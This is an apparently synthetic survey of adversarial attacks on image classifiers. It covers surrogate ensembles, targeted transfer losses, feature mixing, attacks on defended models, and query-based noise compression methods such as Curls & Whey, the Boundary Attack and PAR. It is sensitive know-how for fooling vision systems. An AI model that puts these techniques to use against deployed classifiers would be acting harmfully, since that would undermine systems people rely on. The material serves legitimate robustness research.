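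$$L_{\text{loss}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(y), \qquad L_{\text{logit}} = -\log \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k\right)_y, \qquad L_{\text{prob}} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(y)\right)$$

Averaging the losses is the same as averaging the models' gradients. Averaging losses, probabilities or logits gives the substitutes different weights in the attack. Suppose one substitute gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, while another is already fooled and gives it 0.01. With averaged losses, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is about ten times as large for the fooled model. With averaged probabilities, it is about nine times as large for the model that is not yet fooled. With averaged logits, it is the same size for both.

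In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a plain ensemble of four CNNs fools the ViT on 32.2 per cent of the images, compared with 14.5 per cent for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. VMI-FGSM achieves almost the same rate with only ResNet-50, 31.9 per cent, but it typically needs about 21 gradients per step, while the ensemble needs four. Different networks are therefore a more efficient source of gradients than noisy copies of the image. Attackers can also combine image transformations with several models. When Li and colleagues added momentum and random resizing to their checkpoint attack, its average success on transformers rose from 33.3 to 61.0 per cent.

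An attacker with only one network can make an ensemble out of it. LGV trains the network for a few more epochs at a high learning rate and collects models along the way, while MBA samples models around a single trained solution. In the ImageNet tests by Gubri and colleagues, LGV raised the average success rate over ten targets from 17.7 to 53.5 per cent. A single model made by averaging the weights of LGV's models reached 38.7 per cent, so more than half of the gain came from finding a better point in weight space and the rest from using many models. But LGV reached only 5.0 per cent against ViT-B.

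An attacker choosing public models for an ensemble can pick ones whose gradients have low cosine similarity with one another, because two networks with nearly identical gradients are little more useful than one. Low similarity isn't enough by itself, since an untrained network would also have it. The chosen models must also have something in common with the target.

### How transfer grows with the number of models

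The bound on transferability error is too loose to predict how much extra substitutes help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect with up to 64 public ImageNet classifiers. For each ensemble size *T*, they drew models at random, crafted targeted examples from 100 photographs at a budget of 8/255, and tested them on Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models. The success rate followed

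$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

so every doubling of the ensemble added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 models to 64 gained as much as going from one to two, at 32 times the cost in extra models. According to the paper, scaling up improved success on ordinary classifiers by more than 30 per cent. The slope α depended on the target's architecture, and *C* varied with the target label and the attack's settings. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate stops at 100 per cent.

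Liu and colleagues also derived how fast the attack should approach the best possible one as models are added. With cross-entropy loss and independently drawn models, the remaining gap in loss is about *D*/(2*T*), where *D* is the number of colour values and *T* is the number of models. For a 224 × 224 image and 64 models, that is 150,528/128 ≈ 1,176, whereas a classifier that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9. The formula therefore applies only to ensembles far larger than 64 models. Liu and colleagues treat it only as a sign of convergence, since public models aren't independent.

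Variety among the models may explain part of the trend. The pool includes CNNs and several kinds of transformer, so a larger random sample is more likely to contain a model with an architecture similar to the target's. Results for small ensembles varied widely depending on which models they contained. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of models from the effect of their diversity.

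With plain averaging, the average gradient in MI-FGSM shrank towards zero as the number of models grew from 1 to 30. Liu and colleagues concluded that conflicting gradients stall the attack, but the shrinkage alone doesn't prove this. MI-FGSM rescales the gradient and then uses only its sign, so a short gradient moves the image as far as a long one. Averaging also shortens the gradient when it works as intended, because components specific to individual models cancel. The attack fails only if the remaining direction is no longer useful.

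The common weakness attack (CWA) favours flat regions of the loss and steps on which the models' gradients agree. Adding random changes to the image's spatial frequencies raised its success on one Swin model from 44 to 65 per cent when the chosen label was "car".

Larger ensembles also helped in other experiments. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combines an ensemble with queries to the target, and its targeted success rate rose as the ensemble grew from 4 to 10 to 20 models. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues expanded an ensemble from four models to 40, ten of each architecture, and average success rose from 91.7 to 98.2 per cent. The same expansion raised success only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent for an attack that adjusts how much each model counts in the average as it runs. An ensemble of 40 checkpoints of one ResNet-18 did better than both, at 99.9 per cent, although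 all the targets in that test were CNNs.

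## Making the target give a chosen wrong answer

Extra substitutes help much less when the attacker needs one particular wrong label. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a plain ensemble of four CNNs makes the four transformers misclassify between 32.2 and 67.5 per cent of the images. In the targeted test, a plain ensemble produces the chosen label for 0.0 per cent of the images on the ViT and below 1 per cent on the other three. SU, a method designed for targeted attacks, produces the chosen label for 100 per cent of the images on its own substitute, ResNet-50, but for only 6.2 per cent on VGG-16 and 0.9 per cent on the ViT.

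### Why one label is harder to reach than any

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if any of the 999 wrong classes outscores the correct one, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen class outscores all 999 others. Suppose a perturbation lowers the target model's score for "cat", the correct class, from 12 to 7 and raises its score for the chosen class, "lobster", from 1 to 8. If "fox" scores 9, the model answers "fox", so the perturbation succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one, even though it moved both scores in the intended direction.

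*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how likely individual images were to transfer. For targeted attacks, the average was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no image scored above 0.6. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) suggests that transfer gets harder as the goal gets more specific. An attacker who wants a speech recogniser to output a particular five-word sentence needs one specific result out of about 10²⁶ possibilities.

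The success rate also depends on which wrong label the attacker chooses. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, ranked the classes by the model's scores for the original image and attacked towards labels of different ranks. Their best method succeeded 83.8 per cent of the time for the second-ranked class, 75.0 per cent for the 200th and 52.8 per cent for the last.

Models may also rely on different parts of the image to predict the chosen class. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) mapped the regions that contributed most to the chosen label in 200 adversarial images crafted with VGG-16 as the substitute. VGG-16's regions covered only 38 per cent of ResNet-50's and 25 per cent of Inception-v3's. The regions for the correct class, however, tend to overlap between models, so an untargeted attack can disrupt all of them by changing the same part of the image.

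### The logit loss

The usual loss for a targeted attack is cross-entropy, −log *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the probability the substitute gives the chosen class *t*. With *z*ⱼ as the score (logit) of class *j*, the loss and its derivative are

$$L_{CE} = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t$$

At a probability of 0.5 the derivative is −0.5, and at 0.99 it is only −0.01. The gradient therefore almost vanishes once the attack has fooled the substitute, although the target may still need a much stronger push. Zhao, Liu and Larson instead maximise the chosen class's score directly:

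$$L_{Logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{Logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

This derivative is constant, so the attack can keep raising the score.

The size of the gradient can't be the whole explanation, however, because I-FGSM and its variants use only the gradient's sign. The full gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image shows another difference:

$$\nabla L_{CE} = (1-p_t)\left[\sum_{j \ne t} w_j \nabla z_j - \nabla z_t\right], \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}$$

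The sign function removes the factor 1 − *p*ₜ and leaves the direction in the brackets, unless the factor is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Following this direction raises the chosen class's score but also lowers the scores of competing classes, mainly those that score highest on the substitute. Other models may give high scores to different classes, so this part of the perturbation may not help fool them.

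Results with other losses partly support this explanation. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that the C&W loss, which also uses the scores but lowers those of other classes, transferred much worse than the logit loss. But lowering rivals' scores isn't always harmful. SupHigh does this to several strong rivals, using only the part of that gradient that is perpendicular to the attack's main direction. Zeng and colleagues found that it averaged 40.9 per cent success with a ResNet-50 as the substitute, compared with 38.6 per cent for the logit loss.

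### Hundreds of steps

Earlier studies had typically stopped targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer. Zhao, Liu and Larson ran them for 300, combining momentum, random resizing and a blurred gradient, at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of images that received the chosen label:

| Substitute and target | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
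| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | Logit | 3.3% | 8.7% | 11.2% |

With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the two losses perform almost equally after 20 steps, and most of the logit loss's advantage appears later. The ranking of losses can also reverse with more steps. On an ensemble, a more complicated loss called Po+Trip beat cross-entropy 56.8 to 51.6 per cent after 20 steps but trailed it 84.4 to 87.7 per cent after 100.

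These results only seem to contradict the common claim that extra steps make a perturbation overfit the substitute, because that claim concerns plain I-FGSM. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) still cites I-FGSM's poor transfer as a sign of such overfitting. The attacks in the table resize the image at random before every step, so each step computes the gradient on a slightly different image, and a longer run averages over more of these images. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that random resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or blurring alone made little difference.

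More steps don't help every attack, as the cross-entropy results from VGG-16 show. They also don't remove the gap in success rate between substitute and target. In a separate 300-step test with the logit loss and random resizing, ResNet-50 gave the chosen label for 98.9 per cent of the images crafted on it, while Inception-v3 gave it for 9.2 per cent of the same images.

A lack of resizing may also explain why the benchmark's plain ensemble scored near zero, because its default attack, MI-FGSM, doesn't transform the image. The ensemble method MBA reaches 14.8 per cent on the ViT and 52.3 per cent on Swin.

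### Using more features and more of the image

Newer attacks do much better on undefended models. These are the benchmark's results for a range of methods, with the iterative attacks crafted on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Approach | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | Matching a crop to the whole image | 100.0% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Logit | Logit loss | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
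| CFM | Mixing in clean features | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 46.0% | 21.6% |
| Everywhere | Attacking many regions | 99.8% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| L2T | Learned transformations | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 84.3% | 41.5% |
| TTP | Trained generator | 71.1% | 71.8% | 32.8% | 30.5% | 8.0% |
| M3D | Trained generator | 88.5% | 89.2% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 32.5% |

The figures for the two weakest attacks depend heavily on the set-up. Zeng and colleagues measured success rates from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 of 63.9 per cent for SU and 61.9 per cent for the logit loss, both with random resizing, blurring and momentum. In the benchmark, the logit attack fails on over 40 per cent of the images even on its own substitute, ResNet-50, which partly explains its low transfer. The benchmark's newer ResNet weights may be one reason.

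Adding SU to the logit loss also helps little. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), which introduced SU, explains that the logit can grow without limit and comes to dominate SU's own term, a cosine similarity, which is bounded.

Clean feature mixup (CFM) comes from Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that an attack tends to exploit a few features it finds early on, and that the target may not respond to those. CFM therefore disturbs the substitute's features during the attack. It first runs a batch of unaltered images through the substitute and stores their features *f*ᶜ at the deeper layers. At each later step, every such layer has a 10 per cent chance of mixing the stored features into the current ones:

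$$f'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\odot f_i + \alpha_i \odot f^{c}_{s_i}$$

Here *i* is the image under attack, *sᵢ* is a randomly chosen image from the batch, and αᵢ holds a random mixing ratio between 0 and 0.75 for each channel. Mixing pulls the prediction back towards the correct class if *sᵢ* is the same image, or towards the other image's class if it is different. The perturbation has to produce the chosen label despite this pull.

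With ResNet-50 as the substitute, CFM raised the average success rate on nine other CNNs from 44.0 to 72.0 per cent. It took 3.72 seconds per image, compared with 3.29 for the same attack without it, so extra computation explains little of the gain. The mixed-in features don't have to be clean. On ten harder targets, CFM averaged 61.9 per cent with clean features and 59.2 with features of images already under attack. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) combines clean features with feature perturbations optimised for the attack.

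An attacker can also use the substitute's features to improve a finished example. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes the example in the substitute's feature space and averages the versions produced along the way. For a cross-entropy attack crafted on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-16, this raised the success rate from 11.3 to 50.3 per cent.

The Everywhere attack, by Zeng and colleagues, addresses the mismatch between image regions by trying to put evidence of the chosen class in every part of the picture, including whichever parts the target relies on. At each step, it cuts the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random and places each on its own blank image. It then attacks these nine images and the full one together, all towards the chosen label. When Zeng and colleagues crafted a perturbation for "chickadee" from a blank image, the ordinary logit attack produced one large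 bird and Everywhere produced at least four small ones.

Adding Everywhere to the logit attack on ResNet-50 raised success on Swin from 13.4 to 28.8 per cent and on DenseNet-121 from 70.0 to 78.5 per cent. The substitute's regions also covered 50 to 65 per cent of the target models' regions, compared with 25 to 38 per cent before. That increase is weak evidence for the explanation, because enlarging the substitute's regions raises the measure even if their locations match the targets' no better. Everywhere also processes ten images per step and the baseline only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

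L2T has the highest success rates of the iterative attacks in the table, although it was not designed specifically for targeted attacks. It samples combinations of image transformations at each step and adjusts the sampling probabilities by gradient ascent (*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, 2024). In Wang and colleagues' results, L2T does better than Everywhere on all seven undefended models other than the substitute, although they call Everywhere the state of the art among attacks that transform the input.

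### Generators and recognisable patterns

An attacker can train a generator, a network that outputs a perturbation in a single pass, instead of optimising each image separately. TTP trains one so that the substitute responds to the altered images as it does to real images of the chosen class. M3D trains its generator against two classifiers and reduces the disagreement between them, so that the perturbations rely less on the quirks of either. M3D does better than TTP on every undefended model in the benchmark.

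Generators are fast once trained, but TTP needs a separate one for each combination of substitute and label. Zeng and colleagues calculated that their full comparison, with four substitutes and 1,000 classes, would have required 4,000 generators, so they tested ten classes. On these, TTP averaged 59.8 per cent and CFM combined with Everywhere averaged 75.5 per cent.

Which attack works better also depends on the perturbation budget. Zhao, Liu and Larson crafted perturbations on ResNet-50 and tested them on DenseNet-121. At 16/255, TTP succeeded more often than the logit attack (79.6 per cent against 75.9), but at 8/255 it succeeded less often (37.5 per cent against 44.5). They suggest that TTP relies on visible patterns of the chosen class, which need a larger budget.

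They also ran the logit attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and the resulting images contained recognisable parts of the chosen class. They concluded that targeted transfer depends on robust features that people also recognise, whereas fragile features are enough for untargeted transfer. Results with adversarially trained substitutes fit this view. When Byun and colleagues replaced an ordinary ResNet-50 with a slightly robust one, CFM's average success rate on five transformers rose from 21.8 to 50.7 per cent.

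The conclusion probably doesn't hold in general. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary PGD examples often produced the chosen label on a retrained copy of the model, so fragile features can make targeted attacks transfer between models of the same design. Recognisable features may matter more when the architectures differ.

### Defended targets and the OPS result

Almost every targeted attack in the benchmark fails against four of the five defences. Apart from OPS, no attack succeeds more than 0.4 per cent of the time against adversarial training or randomised smoothing, or more than 2.9 per cent against DiffPure. Against NRP, one ensemble attack reaches 18.1 per cent and the rest reach at most 3.5 per cent. Against the fifth defence, the HGD denoiser, L2T succeeds 86.8 per cent of the time and M3D 80.2 per cent.

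Other defences have proved weaker. On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues attacked an ensemble trained with DVERGE, which makes its members rely on different features so that attacks transfer less. CFM raised the targeted success rate from 14.9 to 59.3 per cent. However, CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the model could output far fewer labels other than the chosen one than on ImageNet.

OPS, which combines random noise with many image transformations, appears to succeed where the other attacks fail. The last column gives I-FGSM's untargeted results for comparison:

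| Target | L2T, targeted | OPS, targeted | I-FGSM, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, undefended | 80.5% | 19.7% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial training | 0.2% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.0% | 36.3% | 26.2% |
| NRP | 2.7% | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| DiffPure | 2.9% | 39.1% | 8.7% |

Taken literally, the scores mean that OPS is about twice as likely to produce the chosen label on these defended models as on the undefended VGG-16. More likely, its scores on the defended models count any wrong label. The adversarially trained model probably misclassifies nearly 40 per cent of the images without any attack, so a score of 45.2 would be unremarkable if any wrong label counted. The benchmark's published formula does count every wrong answer, but the other targeted results cannot have used it, because their scores against adversarial training are close to zero.

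OPS scored higher against all four defences in the untargeted test, so these numbers were not simply copied from it. Until someone counts how often the models returned the chosen label, the OPS figures are poor evidence that a targeted attack can overcome these defences.

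## Noise compression: making the perturbation smaller without losing the attack

An attack that works through a substitute needs much more noise than a direct attack on the same target. Shi, Wang and Han (2019), in *Curls & Whey*, measured the difference on 2,000 images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. For each image they searched for the shortest perturbation that fooled the target, using I-FGSM with the plain gradient instead of its sign. These are the median ℓ₂ lengths:

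| Target | Direct attack | Through ResNet-18 | Through Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.08 | – | 0.67 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.11 | 1.97 | – |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.13 | 2.46 | 1.34 |
| NASNet | 0.12 | 2.19 | 1.38 |

The transferred perturbations are 8 to 19 times as long. As in the earlier linear example, a small perturbation can fool the targets, but part of the transferred noise points in the wrong direction for them. An attacker who can't see the target doesn't know which part to leave out.

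Noise compression starts from an example that already fools the target and shrinks its perturbation while keeping the target's answer wrong. Most methods query the target to find out which noise affects its answer. An attacker who can't query the target has to add more noise.

### Trading noise for transfer

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reported in 2016 that examples which fool the substitute by a wide margin transfer better than examples which barely fool it. Their attack keeps the perturbation short while lowering the term

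$$\max\left(\max_{j \ne t} z_j - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where *z*ⱼ is the substitute's score for class *j*, *t* is the chosen wrong class and κ sets the confidence. With κ = 0, the attack has no reason to continue once the chosen class draws level with its strongest rival. With κ = 20, it keeps adding noise until the chosen class leads by 20. If switching to another model costs the chosen class 8 points of its lead, the first example fails there and the second still leads by 12.

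The budget has a similar effect. In *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), a conventional attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 succeeds on 5.2 per cent of the images at a budget of 4/255, 15.4 per cent at 8/255 and 43.4 per cent at 16/255. Each doubling of the budget nearly triples the success rate. It also makes the images worse, as their structural similarity to the originals (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) falls from 0.86 to 0.79 and then to 0.60.

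Zhao and colleagues tested five attacks that use trained generators at budgets of up to 32/255, and success generally rose with the budget for all five. They also retrained one generator, GAP, at different budgets. The versions trained at a moderate 8/255 to 16/255 did best, even when the test budget was larger.

### Curls & Whey, step by step

Curls & Whey uses a substitute for its gradients and the target's answers for everything else. Its first stage, Curls, follows two paths from the original image, *A* and *B*:

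$$x^{A}_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left\{x^{A}_t \mp \alpha\, g^{A}_t\right\}, \qquad x^{B}_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left\{x^{B}_t + \alpha\, g^{B}_t\right\}$$

Path *B* climbs the substitute's loss at every step, as I-FGSM does. Path *A* starts with the minus sign and descends that loss, which makes the substitute more confident in the correct answer. Once the target's loss rises from one step to the next, path *A* switches permanently to climbing. The attack computes each gradient *g* on the substitute, at a point shifted by random noise and by the average direction of the adversarial examples already found for that image.

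The descent is meant to find a shorter path to the target's decision boundary. Where the loss rises only slowly along the direct route, the boundary may be closer from a neighbouring starting point. At the end of a round, the attack keeps whichever successful endpoint is nearer to the original image. It then runs a binary search along the straight line between that endpoint and the original, testing the midpoint and moving closer to the original if the target still misclassifies it.

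The second stage, Whey, removes noise that the binary search can't, because that search only scales the whole perturbation up or down. It has two steps:

1. **By groups.** Whey collects all entries of the perturbation that have the same value, beginning with the largest in size. It halves one group at a time and queries the target, and undoes the change if the target returns the correct label.
2. **At random.** Whey sets each entry to zero with a probability of 1 per cent, queries the target, and again undoes the change if the attack no longer works. A Tiny-ImageNet image has 12,288 colour values, so each attempt covers about 123 of them.

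Every stage queries the target. Curls needs its class scores, to compute the loss, while the binary search and Whey need only its label. The ablation below used Inception-ResNet-v2 as the substitute and Inception-v3 as the target. The query counts follow from the published settings for Tiny-ImageNet:

| After this stage | Queries in the stage | Median noise | Average noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curls, two paths | 80 | 1.31 | 2.32 |
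| Binary search | 40 | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| Whey, by groups | 40 | 0.94 | 1.47 |
| Whey, at random | 40 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

Compression shortens the median perturbation by 36 per cent. The curled path itself does little to shorten it, since plain I-FGSM reached a median of 1.33 on the same pair of models, almost the same as Curls before compression. However, I-FGSM used 200 queries, so Curls may still find a starting point more efficiently.

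On ImageNet photographs, the full method used 7 to 29 per cent less noise than I-FGSM, depending on the pair of models. For attacks transferred from ResNet-101 to DenseNet-161, for instance, the median noise fell from 2.06 to 1.87. The reductions were often larger on Tiny-ImageNet, such as 39 per cent for ResNet-18 to Inception-v3. An ImageNet picture has 12 times as many colour values as a Tiny-ImageNet picture, but the attack had only three times as many queries to test them.

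For targeted attacks, Shi and colleagues first blend the original image with a real picture of the chosen class, using binary search to find a mixture that the target model assigns to that class. The substitute model's gradient at this mixture sets the direction of the first step. Without this direction, I-FGSM and its relatives rarely reached the chosen label with little noise.

A compressed example is only known to fool the model that the attacker queried while compressing it. Noise that has little effect on that model may be needed to fool another, and compression also reduces the margin that helps an example transfer. The uncompressed version is therefore the better choice for an attacker who wants to fool several unknown models.

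### Shrinking noise with labels alone

Many services return only a label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that labels are enough to find perturbations about as small as those of gradient attacks. Their Boundary Attack uses no substitute. It starts from an image of random pixels that the target misclassifies, and repeats the update

$$x' = x^{*} + a\,\frac{\eta}{\|\eta\|_2} + b\,\frac{x - x^{*}}{\|x - x^{*}\|_2}, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

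Here *x* is the original image and *x*\* is the closest adversarial example so far. The first added term is a random sideways step, which the attack corrects so that the distance to the original stays the same. The second term moves the image slightly closer to the original. If the target still misclassifies *x*′, the attack replaces *x*\* with *x*′. Otherwise, it discards *x*′.

The attack adjusts its two step sizes to the shape of the decision boundary. Where the boundary is almost flat, about half of all sideways steps should leave the image misclassified, so the attack reduces the sideways step size *a* if far fewer do. It reduces *b*, the size of the steps towards the original, if too few of those steps succeed, and it has converged when *b* approaches zero.

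On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per colour value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The figure was 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, both of which use gradients. However, the Boundary Attack requires many queries. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it may need hundreds of thousands of updates to find a good example.

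Later attacks use better-chosen steps. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Guessing Smart*, bias the random direction towards certain image frequencies and regions, and towards a substitute model's gradient. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) replaces the random directions with ones that vary a model's outputs more. With this change, the Boundary Attack needed fewer than 3,500 queries to match what two other label-only attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, achieved with 10,000.

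HopSkipJump estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, steps out that way, and then moves straight back towards the original until it meets the boundary again. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proves that, if the boundary is flat, a slanted step ends closer to the original. Suppose the original is 5 units from the current example, 3 behind the boundary and 4 along it. After the return to the boundary, a perpendicular step of length 1 reduces the distance to 4.24. A slanted step of the same length reduces it to 4.01 if it goes to the point where a line from the original just touches the circle of radius 1 around the current example.

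### Starting from a transferred example

The Boundary Attack can start from any example that the target gets wrong, including one crafted on a substitute. In two studies by the same group, the Boundary Attack started from random images against a ResNet-101 on ImageNet and reduced the median distance from the original from 58.6 to 16.3. I-FGSM examples from a DenseNet-161 fooled a ResNet-101 at a median distance of 1.8, using 576 queries per image to find the right amount of noise. The difference disappears on the much smaller Tiny-ImageNet images, where the Boundary Attack reached 1.55 against Inception-v3 and I-FGSM reached 1.97 or 1.33, depending on the substitute. Random search becomes less efficient as the number of pixels grows, so starting from a transferred example is most useful for large images.

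In *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, Shi, Han and Tian (2020) give a theoretical reason for starting this way. They assume that larger random perturbations are more likely to fool the target, and that each step of the attack depends only on the current noise. Under these assumptions, the expected noise after a fixed number of queries increases with the starting noise.

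Their attack, Customized Adversarial Boundary (CAB), also changes how the Boundary Attack draws its random direction. With *z* = *x*\* − *x* for the current noise, it uses

$$\eta \sim \mathcal{N}\left(-\bar\eta_{\text{failed}},\; \operatorname{diag}(z^2)\right)$$

The variance makes the random step larger on colour values that already have a lot of noise, so a value with noise of 3 typically gets a step three times as large as a value with noise of 1. The mean points away from the average of the directions that have failed since the last success. CAB also restricts each step to the colour values with the most noise, and it shortens the steps after every success because successes get rarer as the noise shrinks.

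The proof that this variance removes the most noise per step isn't convincing, because putting all the variance on the single largest value would remove even more in expectation. The rule does make the step resemble, on average, the direction exactly opposite to *z*, which gives the shortest result. But it is better understood as a compromise that still explores other values.

### Removing noise patch by patch

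*Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that noise may be needed to fool the target model in one part of an image but have no effect elsewhere. Its method, PAR, is a decision-based attack that begins with random noise and needs no substitute model.

For a rectangular patch *P*, let *z̃*_κ be the current noise multiplied by κ inside the patch and unchanged outside it. The noise sensitivity of the patch is the smallest factor at which the target *f* still gets the image wrong:

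$$\mathrm{Sens}(P) = \min\left\{\kappa \in [0,1] : f(x + \tilde z_\kappa) \ne f(x)\right\}$$

A sensitivity of 0 means the attack can delete all the noise in the patch, and a sensitivity of 1 means even a slight reduction brings back the correct label.

Uniform shrinking stalls because the most sensitive patch sets the limit. Suppose an image has two patches, each with noise of length 10, for a total length of √200 ≈ 14.1. The first has a sensitivity of 0.9, meaning the attack fails if its noise shrinks below 90% of its original length. The second has a sensitivity of 0, so its noise can be removed entirely, and neither patch affects the other. An attack that scales all the noise by the same factor must stop at 0.9, with a total length of 12.7. Removing the second patch's noise leaves 10, and shrinking the first patch's noise then gives 9. The Boundary Attack doesn't scale every value by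 exactly the same factor, but on average it treats all pixels alike. Shi and colleagues show that the attack's failed steps are more likely to result from changes to the sensitive patches.

Measuring every patch's sensitivity would take too many queries, so PAR keeps two masks with one entry per patch. The noise mask *M*_N holds the length of the noise in each patch. The sensitivity mask *M*_S starts at 1 everywhere and changes to 0 for a patch whose noise the attack has tried and failed to remove. Their product,

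$$M_Q = M_N \odot M_S$$

ranks the patches by how much a query could gain. PAR repeats these steps:

1. Take the patch with the highest value in *M*_Q and set its noise to zero.
2. Round the image to whole colour values and query the target.
3. If the target is still wrong, keep the change and update *M*_N. If it is right, restore the noise and set the patch's entry in *M*_S to 0.
4. When every entry of *M*_Q is 0, halve the patch width and reset both masks.

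For ImageNet pictures, the patches shrink from 56 pixels across to 28, 14 and then 7. Testing every patch at all four sizes would take 1,360 queries, but PAR averaged about 247 against a small ViT because it doesn't retest patches it has already cleared of noise. Starting at 14 pixels took 449 queries and left more noise after the Boundary Attack had used the rest of the 1,000 allowed queries, with a median of 9.17 compared with 8.62 when starting at 56.

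PAR is more useful for preparing the ground for another attack than on its own. The table gives median ℓ₂ distances on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The last target is a small ViT with a CNN in front, and each combined attack used no more queries than the attack it improves:

| Noise after | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | R26+S/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 40.5 | 28.8 | 34.5 | 41.2 |
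| PAR | 4.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Boundary Attack | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| PAR, then Boundary Attack | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| CAB | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| PAR, then CAB | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

PAR alone removes 80 to 89 per cent of the random noise, and it shortens the Boundary Attack's final perturbations by 39 to 58 per cent. It doesn't help every attack on every model. SurFree, which uses the geometry of the boundary to guide its search, reached a perturbation size of 3.34 on ViT-B/16 by itself and 3.41 after PAR.

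PAR was designed for ViTs, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it works better on them than on CNNs. On ordinary ImageNet classifiers, it cut the Boundary Attack's median noise by 48 per cent for ViT-S/16, 46 per cent for VGG-19 and 55 per cent for ResNet-101. Random starting noise probably contains large redundant regions whatever the architecture.

These figures also can't be used to estimate how much of a transferred perturbation is redundant, because PAR's tests began with random noise. Random noise covers the picture evenly, whereas a perturbation crafted on a substitute is already concentrated on what that model responds to. PAR could start from such an example instead. The same group's later attack, described in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Attack with Customized Iteration and Sampling* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022), combines transfer-based and decision-based methods.

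### Transfer gradients as a prior for queries

When the target returns scores, an attacker can estimate its gradient by nudging the image and watching the loss. The random gradient-free method (RGF) averages over *q* random directions *u*ᵢ of length 1:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i$$

An Inception-v3 input has 268,203 colour values, so a gradient estimated from 50 random directions has a cosine of only about √(50/268,203) ≈ 0.014 with the true gradient.

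Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, tilt the random directions towards the substitute's gradient. Their method is called P-RGF. If *v* is that gradient, scaled to length 1, and ξᵢ is a random direction perpendicular to it, they use

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,\xi_i$$

λ sets how much the attack relies on the substitute's gradient *v*, from not at all at λ = 0 to entirely at λ = 1. The best λ depends on the cosine between *v* and the target's gradient. P-RGF estimates this cosine from the change in the target's loss along *v* and along ten random directions.

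The formula for the best λ shows that even a poor substitute is valuable. With *D* colour values and *q* queries, the best λ is 1 whenever the squared cosine is at least (2*q* − 1)/(*D* + 2*q* − 2). For 50 queries and an Inception-v3 input, a cosine of 0.019 is enough. Below about 0.002, the substitute is no better than a random direction and the best λ is 0.

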